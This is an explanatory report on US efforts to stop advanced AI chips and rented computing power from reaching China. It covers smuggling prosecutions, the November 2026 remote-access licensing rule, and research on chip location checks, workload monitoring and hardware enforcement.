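Seizures are the most solid figures on chip smuggling, but they are the least useful for estimating its total volume. Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026 and another 30 in October. They have linked one network to seizures worth over $25 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That could be most of what the network shipped or a hundredth of it. A rise in seizures could mean either more smuggling or more inspections. Officials have not disclosed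 the type of chip or the final destination, so it is not certain that all of these servers were bound for China.

### The court cases

A prosecution can uncover years of earlier shipments, which a seizure usually can't. The US Justice Department has brought roughly six chip-smuggling cases, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*.

The $160 million Texas case is the firmest evidence of smuggling because it ended in guilty pleas. Hao Global and its founder admitted in October 2025 to exporting or trying to export H100s and H200s. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that more than $50 million in Chinese wire transfers funded the scheme. The ring allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 chips from this case as having reached China, since the $160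 million includes failed attempts.

In the largest case, from March 2026, prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other men of diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of them went to China, but the indictment specifies only about $510 million worth that did, all within a few weeks in spring 2025. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against treating the $2.5 billion as the amount diverted there. Epoch AI's model assumes that at least half of the servers went to China. The defendants allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels from real ones.

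In October 2026, prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer, a US supplier, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million of servers. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes one shipment of 27 servers that went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer in China. Courts have not yet decided this case or the Super Micro case.

Taiwan charged nine people in August 2026, including an Nvidia employee, over a plan to export 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They allegedly gave Japan as the destination, and 74 of the servers reached China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told reporters the year before that a Blackwell system weighed nearly two tonnes and would not fit in a backpack. But one of the defendants texted a colleague to have the driver bring a forklift, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling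 fears rose*.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard it is to tell a genuine customer from a front company. From 2023 to November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Most of its directors were reportedly in China, and an Alibaba subsidiary had given it a loan secured by its Malaysian business.

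US authorities opened an investigation in 2024 into whether Megaspeed had also sent chips to China. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips but could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, but it has not published a count. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and nobody has proved that the missing chips went to China. In its database of allegations, Epoch AI counts the missing chips as about 111,000 H100-equivalents, well over a third of the total, so this dispute noticeably affects its estimate.

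Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal block list in June 2025. Shipping records show that more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips still went to the company over the next eight months, according to a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, until 23 November 2026. They included an Alibaba subsidiary, and Alibaba called its inclusion "erroneous", according to the Reuters report *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

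Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. Nvidia's board reinstated him on the day of the blacklisting. He had long said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting his company's chips, but on 3 December he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening, according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*.

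### Enforcement and the transit countries

BIS has a small budget for the amount of trade it polices. CNAS put BIS's entire 2025 budget at $191 million, which had to cover every kind of controlled technology, and the White House asked Congress for $313 million for 2026. The 2026 spending package set aside at least $10 million for enforcing the controls on advanced chips. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, up from $3.4 million in March 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. That month's exports were worth nearly ten times BIS's annual budget. CNAS also estimates that smugglers in three reported cases made about $140 million in profit, compared with the $55 million a year that BIS spent on export enforcement.

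Much of the checking therefore falls to companies that profit from the sale. About three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance. Nvidia requires buyers of its best servers to accept inspections, but Nvidia and Super Micro often left the inspections to local salespeople. Smugglers can also fool inspectors. In written testimony to a House committee, the policy researcher Gregory Allen cited smugglers who copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and stuck them on other machines before an inspection.

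Some signs that chips may be diverted are visible without an inspection. The Bangkok company reportedly received $2.5 billion of Super Micro's servers. Grunewald points out that running them would have taken more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Anyone who compared the order with that capacity had reason to ask where the servers were going.

Diversion is concentrated in countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where a large order can look normal because they have real data centres and busy ports. Until November 2026, companies there could also buy advanced chips without a licence. American investigators also need local help. Singapore prosecutes people who lie to suppliers about where servers will end up, and has charged four individuals and four companies, but it does not enforce US export controls as such. Its prime minister,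 Lawrence Wong, says Megaspeed's chips never entered the country. Malaysia has adopted its own permit rule for American AI chips at Washington's request.

In November 2026 the United States extended its licence requirement to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. This makes it harder for front companies in those countries to buy chips, but gives smugglers a reason to set up elsewhere. C4ADS traced diverted shipments through Malaysia, Vietnam and India, and Vietnam and India are not on the new list.

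## Can rented computing power be controlled at the data centre?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could usually rent them in a third country. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for chips in foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is too low to train a frontier model. Enforcement is the weak point because chip sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are.

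### Why Chinese companies rent

As the export controls tightened, demand moved to China's neighbours. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The southern state of Johor has 16 of Malaysia's 27 new data centres. UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* attributes this to fairly cheap electricity and connections to undersea cables. Alibaba's cloud business has six data centres in Malaysia, and TikTok's parent company uses capacity in Johor.

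The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that data centres abroad would supply about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity by the end of the year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027. It placed about three quarters of the rented capacity in Southeast Asia. These estimates predate the new rule.

Chinese companies may have used some of this capacity to develop the country's best models. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The United States does not allow exports of Blackwell chips to China, so if he is right, the companies either rented them or used smuggled ones.

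Companies that rent computing power depend on its owner, and Chinese companies know this. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that in the week before the rule came out, a large Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad before Washington acted, and that smaller laboratories were considering the same.

### The cloud provider as gatekeeper

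Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that governments regulate AI partly through the companies that rent out chips. These companies would secure the models and hardware in their care, keep records, verify what customers do, and enforce the rules by cutting customers off. A provider knows how many chips an account has used and for how long, but much less about who controls the account. From usage alone, without reading the customer's data, it can tell whether a customer is using enough chips to be training a frontier model.

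In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer checks for cloud companies. American providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately owned the accounts, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The proposal would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia chips. Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* discusses the cloud measures of that period.

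Congress has tried to bring rented chips under export control law. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the controls. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says BIS could then require licences for remote access to a controlled item and impose penalties, as it does for exports. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* says the power would apply where use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

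The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not acted on it by mid-November, according to Head Topics' *Chinese AI Firms Seek Overseas Nvidia Capacity*. In its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the AI policy institute IAPS considers the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow.

Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, may become law first. It also contains provisions against Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Neither chamber had yet voted on the final package.

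### What the November rule requires

Without waiting for Congress, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that attaches the restriction to the chips. Anyone who exports advanced chips, ships them between foreign countries or transfers them within one needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies headquartered in China, Macau or 21 other places under a US arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual TPP ratings. These companies' subsidiaries elsewhere count too, as they do for chip sales.

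Several details make the rule broader than this summary suggests.

Data centres count together towards the threshold if a network lets them share work as a single pool, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading 2,000 chips across four connected buildings.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) cites BIS's explanation that the phrase "to or for" also covers a non-Chinese customer who trains or helps train models for a Chinese company, or supplies it with models.

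A supplier counts as knowing about a prohibited use if it is aware of a high probability of one. BIS expects the supplier to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

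**Duties after installation.** If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold a year after its chips arrive, it needs a licence then. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, even though the chips don't move. WilmerHale notes that the requirement applies to operators who had no part in importing the chips, including American companies running data centres abroad. Suppliers who ship without a licence must warn the recipient about the restriction, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

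**Existing customers.** Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that don't obtain one may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule does not make clear which existing prohibition such a licence would lift.

**Recommender systems.** No licence is needed if the Chinese company uses the computing power only for a commercial system that ranks, filters or suggests products or content, and the exporter files a report with BIS. This exemption matters to online retailers and social media companies. It does not cover systems that generate new content. But chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so the exemption depends on someone checking how the chips are used.

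BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption of denial. Officials therefore decide on each large rental, and the rule's effect will depend on how many they approve.

A separate part of the same rule requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever they will be used for. Officials will consider how well the country controls its own exports and how far it cooperates with BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt as long as their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on what they shipped and to whom. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination that needs a licence, except for transactions involving only preapproved entities.

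An American cloud company therefore doesn't need a licence to install chips in Johor on account of the location, but it does need one if it plans to rent Chinese companies chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million.

### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, so a customer would exceed the limit with 758 of them, or 95 eight-chip servers. Five racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 system, which holds 72 chips per rack, would also exceed it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer order more than twice the limit each year without a licence.

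Suppose a Chinese developer rents 758 H100s for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, to train a model. Each chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that:

758 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

At the same rate, reaching the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take about 13 months, and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take more than ten years. Training with 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve these times, but that would still be far too slow for a frontier developer. The threshold therefore blocks large training runs.

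It leaves much more room for using existing models. A trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits needs two H100 servers, so 95 servers could run 47 copies at once. That is too few for a popular chatbot but enough for a company's internal programmers, or for a team of AI agents looking for weaknesses in someone's network. A developer could also adapt an existing model or test training methods on a small scale.

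The limit also applies to each data centre or linked group, not to each customer. Two Chinese companies renting 400 H100s each at the same site would together exceed it. But one company could rent 7,000 by taking 700 from each of ten unconnected data centres, and none of the ten would exceed it. Training one model across all ten would be slow, and connecting them to do so could make them a linked group. The company could still run separate experiments, or copies of a finished model, without connecting them.

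The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that chips installed there have not left the country, so there is no export to license. Under the rule, a Chinese company could rent 2,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence, but its provider in Johor would need one for the same number. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to cover some foreign use of chips in the United States, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. In the meantime, the gap may push some Chinese demand towards American data centres, where US investigators can at least demand records.

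### Does BIS have the authority?

The 2018 statute lets BIS control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology, but it does not mention remote access. Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access*, written before the rule came out, argues that renting was never a loophole, because BIS had treated it as outside the law since its 2009 advisory opinion. BIS also cannot easily call renting a transfer of technology, because it said in 2004 that a foreigner who merely operates a controlled item receives no controlled technology. Receiving such technology would mean getting information covering six activities, from installation to refurbishing, and someone who rents a chip learns none of this.

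Even FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that backs the Remote Access Security Act, made the same point in June, writing that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when a foreign company trains models on American chips remotely. WilmerHale notes that BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the bill. A company challenging the rule in court would quote both statements to argue that BIS lacks this authority.

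BIS's best answer is that the rule licenses the movement and use of hardware, and that BIS has long restricted exports according to what the recipient will do with them. This argument is fairly strong for new shipments but weaker for chips already abroad. American regulations help BIS by counting a change in an item's end use as an in-country transfer. But the operator still owns and runs the chips, and a judge might doubt that serving a new customer changes what they are used for.

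The rule's origins are also unusual. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to issue it. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted by Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, said they had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. WilmerHale reads the announcement as a sign of disagreement inside the government. If the defence bill passes with the remote-access provisions included, Congress will settle at least part of the question of authority for future rentals, but not for past ones.

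### Was renting already forbidden?

BIS claims that many of those earlier rentals were illegal. The 2023 headquarters test applies to chips shipped "for an entity" based in China, and BIS now says this always covered chips in a data centre where such a company had remote use of more than half the computing power. It has advised companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

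The old test and the new one catch different data centres. In these examples, a single Chinese company rents the chips:

| H100s at the data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP (2026 rule) | Over half the computing power (2023 rule, as BIS reads it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 700 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 1,500 | Yes | Yes |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | Yes | No |

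Together they make it harder to split a large rental among small sites, because a Chinese company has to stay under the threshold at each data centre and also remain a minority user there.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's account of the past "contestable", and the agency's own record gives reason to agree. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to cloud companies that train models for Chinese firms was a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. If BIS had believed that large rentals to Chinese firms were generally illegal, it would probably have said so then. A year later, in guidance on exports to Chinese-owned companies, BIS (2026) said that genuine data centre operators did not have to stop using their chips if they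 were otherwise following the regulations.

Nvidia seems to have used a similar threshold shortly before the rule appeared. It told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). A limit on revenue does not match a limit on computing power exactly, since some customers pay more per chip than others. Companies that rented most of their chips to Chinese firms before November, as Megaspeed may have done, have the most to lose if courts accept BIS's reading.

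### Knowing the customer's customer

In the 2025 Malaysian rental, Chinese engineers carried their training data in suitcases and used about 300 servers, roughly three times the new rule's threshold if each held eight H100s. The rental would now need a licence, because the customer on paper, a Kuala Lumpur company, was obtaining computing power for a Chinese one. But a supplier who looked up the Kuala Lumpur company's Malaysian directors would have found nothing wrong.

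BIS anticipated some of this by requiring the checks to look for indirect ownership and control, so that a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by spinning off a subsidiary. Holland & Knight observes that looking for control goes further than the usual check on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. Control is also harder to establish, because an investor can control a company through a loan, a side agreement or being its only large customer, and these need not appear in a public register.

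The supplier may also be several contracts away from the person using the chips. Nvidia might sell processors to a server maker, which sells servers to a data centre operator, which leases them to a cloud company, which rents them to a start-up that trains models for someone else. Each firm has commercial reasons to keep its customer list from its supplier. Under the presumption of knowledge, suppliers can refuse to ship to a data centre that does not answer their questions, but the presumption does little against one that gives complete but false answers.

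Officials also cannot easily check from outside. At about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, 758 H100s and their supporting equipment draw less than one megawatt. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. In a 50-megawatt building, the chips that break the rule could account for 2 per cent of the electricity. Export Law Blog doubted that BIS could detect violations in distant server farms. BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion, which gives their governments a reason to look for violations.

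Suppliers have so far refused more business than the rule requires. Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* that Nvidia halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and that some sellers told cloud companies they could not buy chips if any of the computing power went to Chinese clients. Those sellers have in effect replaced a limit of 758 H100s with zero, which is much easier to explain to a customer and to defend to BIS. Thousands of B300 chips meant for data centres with Chinese clients needed new buyers, and the price of renting one fell by about 7 per cent in a month.

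Some Chinese developers who can no longer rent computing power in Johor may instead buy smuggled chips at home, where no American supplier can ask who the customer is. Head Topics reports that traders in China were already stockpiling restricted chips before the rule appeared because they expected a crackdown.

Malaysia plans to make its data centres disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures could expose a warehouse that has bought thousands of chips but is not running them, though it would not identify a data centre's customers.

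## Can chips and data centres report where they are and what they are doing?

Chips can already report roughly where they are, and monitors can usually detect whether a chip is training a model. Hardware that would stop forbidden work exists only as designs and simulations. A location check might have shown whether Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips were still in Southeast Asia, and a workload monitor might have shown that someone was using them to train a model. Neither would have shown who was renting the chips or which company the model was for.

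### Locating a chip

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe what it needs: a secret key unique to each chip, software on the chip that can reply, and a network of trusted "landmark" servers whose positions are known. The check has five steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
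2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip and that nobody prepared it in advance.
4. The landmark works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.
5. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of their circles.

The calculation in the fourth step is:

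maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 1,500 km. Signals travel about a third slower in optical fibre, which cuts the limit to about 1,000 km if the whole route is fibre. The chip is usually closer still, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays.

A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore could rule out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. A landmark in Hanoi would need a reply in under a millisecond to do the same, because the Chinese border is only about 140 km away. Precision therefore depends on having landmarks close to the chips. The method in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) located a chip to within 79 km where landmarks were dense and to within 298 km where the nearest reliable one was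 further away.

The same paper points out that a data centre operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because the chip may be in Shenzhen or the network in Johor may be busy. A regulator would have to require fast replies and treat a slow or missing one as a reason to inspect.

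It would also have to allow for ordinary delays, or honest operators would fail the check. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to run the checks over mobile phone networks, calculates that every extra millisecond of allowance would let a dishonest operator conceal about 100 km of fibre. In simulation, its design cut the variation in reply times to 2.6 milliseconds and rejected every reply relayed over 300 km.

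Avellar and Grunewald list other weaknesses. If the verifier assumes ordinary internet speeds, an unusually fast connection can make a chip look closer than it is. An attacker who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements. The check also works only once the chip is installed and connected to a network. The servers that Malaysian customs officers found at Kuala Lumpur airport would not have responded to it, although a regulator with a register of chips might have noticed that they never came online.

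Owners physically hold their chips, so they might be able to extract the secret key and use it to answer location checks from somewhere else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) argues that stronger physical protection of the key would make these checks much more trustworthy than they are on existing chips. It also suggests that the chip could protect the owner's privacy by measuring the distance itself and reporting only that it is in a permitted area.

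Chips already sold are harder to check because they would need new firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, and an owner with something to hide has no reason to install it. Some chips, including the H100, have a feature meant to stop owners from going back to older firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says this feature is probably not secure enough, so reliable checks may require new chips.

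Cost is a weaker objection. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari, drawing on the same earlier research, estimates a total of under $1 million over several years. Even $12.5 million is less than 3 per cent of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS's 2027 budget.

If a chip does not reply, BIS could ask to see it. Avellar and Grunewald propose that officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a tenth of an operator's chips were missing, a request for 30 would include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. Staff would have to check for swapped serial numbers, but nobody would have to travel to the data centre, where an operator can use dummy servers to deceive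 inspectors.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia introduced its own location software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. It is mainly a maintenance tool: a program on each server collects data such as power use, temperature and faults, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia, the program's source code is public and it cannot change the server's settings. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia has also developed a way to estimate a chip's location from network delays.

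Customers could at first decline to use the software. Jacobs concluded in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was therefore unlikely to do much against smuggling. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use the software if they wanted to become official partners. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia will use the software to verify the identity and location of chips during BIS audits, and will inspect some sites in person after delivery.

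Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Megaspeed alone imported at least 136,000. Nvidia has not announced penalties for customers who refuse. It has also not given a timetable or the exact method for checking locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software's cryptographic identity check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so it excludes the H100 and H200, the chips in the Texas smuggling case.

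The Chip Security Act would turn a company policy into a legal duty by directing the Commerce Department to require a way to verify the location of exported advanced chips. The techniques would have to be "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. Chipmakers would have to report credible information about diversion, and the department would have to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

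The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that it was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill by November. In early December congressional leaders cleared it for the final package, together with the AI Overwatch Act, but it is not yet law. Eastland describes the requirement as location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the Commerce Department may be able to accept something weaker than timed replies.

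An industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. The claim that it might be infeasible is now hard to defend, since researchers have built a basic prototype on H100s and Nvidia is requiring customers to install its own product. The objection that tracking is untested still has some force, because no one, including Nvidia, has published results showing how well the software works against an operator who is trying to deceive it.

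### Telling training from other work

A cloud provider records how many chips a customer uses and for how long, how the chips are connected, and how much data passes between them. Training is recognisable from these records because thousands of chips work in step and exchange results after each batch of data, whereas separate copies of a model running inference exchange very little.

Training and inference also draw power differently. Training keeps chips near full power for days or months, with sudden drops to 20–25 per cent that last seconds, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Demand from inference rises and falls irregularly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which operators had about 21 per cent spare power capacity when running inference but only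 3 per cent when training, because all the servers peak together during training.

It is harder to tell from outside a data centre what its chips are doing. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rhythm of a training run in a whole data centre's power use, but its tests used simulated data because real measurements were not available. Ansari adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Electricity readings can therefore give an inspector a reason to visit, but not proof of what the chips were doing.

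Readings from the chips themselves are much more informative. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier that distinguished ML training from other workloads with 98.2 per cent accuracy. The counters reveal nothing about the customer's code, data or weights, which also answers much of the objection about trade secrets.

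Even with 98 per cent accuracy, the classifier would produce many false alarms. It wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the jobs that were not training. If a provider checked 10,000 jobs and ten were hidden training runs, it would probably catch all ten but also flag about 300 other jobs. Providers can raise the threshold for flagging a job to reduce false alarms, but they will then miss more training.

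When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to fool them. Rahman and Tajdari tested one against 20 types of disguise. They trained it on 19 types and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each type. It averaged 92 per cent, but fell below 90 per cent on five types and to 43 per cent on the hardest.

A cloud customer cannot alter the counters, but the owner of the hardware can replace the readings with false ones. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy from five-second recordings. Training stands out mainly by a brief fall in power use when the chip updates the weights, because that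 step depends more on memory speed than on calculation.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested four ways of disguising training. A detector that had not seen the disguise before still caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of them. It caught 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth, and at least 98 per cent after they added a rule to detect the dip in power. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so a 90-day run would take 125 to 293 days.

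These results come from one chip and from models of at most 21 billion parameters. Inspectors would also need physical access to the hardware and would probably have to be on site continuously. That might be acceptable under a treaty with its own inspectors, but it is a lot to ask of a private data centre in Johor.

Even a perfect detector would leave some legal questions open. BIS's November rule exempts recommender systems, for example, so an inspector would need to know what kind of model a company was training, and neither classifier was designed to identify that.

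### What a signed record adds

Attestation lets a chip prove its identity and condition. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. On request, the chip measures its firmware and settings and signs the result, which a verifier compares with the values the manufacturer expects. Nvidia's version returns a pass or a fail and runs daily or on demand.

A pass shows that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered. It doesn't show what program is running. But if the firmware also produced and signed the power and memory readings, those readings would be much harder to falsify. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs this protection against a dishonest owner.

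More advanced attestation could also cover what a chip is computing. Modern chips can run a program in a protected area that the machine's operator cannot see into. In principle, the chip could then sign a statement for a regulator that a training run stayed below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or did not use a banned dataset, without revealing the developer's model or data.

Ansari rates this as needing more research. In the systems he reviewed, the protected area covered only one chip at a time, but a frontier training run uses thousands. Manufacturers also designed it to protect cloud customers from one another and from the provider's staff, not to withstand an owner who takes the chip apart. Intel's earlier protected areas for ordinary processors repeatedly had security flaws.

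In another approach, the developer would save copies of the weights at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used. An inspector could rerun a few randomly chosen stretches of training and check whether they produced the same weights. To protect the developer's secrets, both sides would do this on a cluster they trusted. Researchers have not yet developed a version that is both efficient and provably secure.

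### Stopping work that is not allowed

A regulator can learn of a violation through location checks and monitoring, but someone still has to act on it. Fleet Intelligence cannot switch off a chip, even one that is found in China. Researchers have proposed three main ways for hardware to enforce a rule.

**Time-limited licences.** A chip could be licensed to perform a fixed amount of computing, and slow down or stop when it reaches that limit. To continue, the owner would need a new licence signed by a regulator. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that the licence could be delivered on a drive, so the chip need not be online. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock later.

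Suppose each licence allowed an H100 to perform 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or about 90 days of training. An operator with 1,000 chips would need to renew three times before it could reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would give the regulator three chances to refuse. If a chip disappeared, the regulator could stop issuing licences for it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues think that manufacturers could add licensing to existing chips through firmware within a year, but that determined owners could get around it. A stronger design would put up to 10,000 small security circuits across a new chip, each able to halt part of it. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 circuits would use around half a per cent as many transistors as the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari doubts that such small circuits have enough room for defences against physical attack.

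Licensing could also enforce limits on location. In *5G CATS*, a chip receives short-lived permissions to run, and one that fails a location check pauses until it passes the next. An alternative is to erase the chip's key after a single failure, but the paper found this would also disable compliant chips that replied late.

A chip could encrypt a model's weights whenever they leave it, so that only approved chips could decrypt and run them. A thief could still copy the encrypted file, but would need an approved chip to use it, and chips are physical objects that a regulator can count and withhold.

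Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a version of locking in which a regulator or international body holds the keys and must approve each release. They expect it to take one to five years to develop. Locking does not stop a developer from misusing its own model, and it protects only models trained on the new hardware. A single unencrypted copy would run on any ordinary chip already sold.

**Adjustable throttling.** Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose slowing a chip down instead of stopping it. They have in mind an AI system that may be behaving dangerously, when nobody is sure enough to shut it off. Their design limits four parts of the chip's memory system:

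- the size of its main on-chip memory, the L2 cache;
- the delay in fetching data from that cache;
- the rate at which the cache can deliver data;
- the rate at which each processing unit can reach its own local memory.

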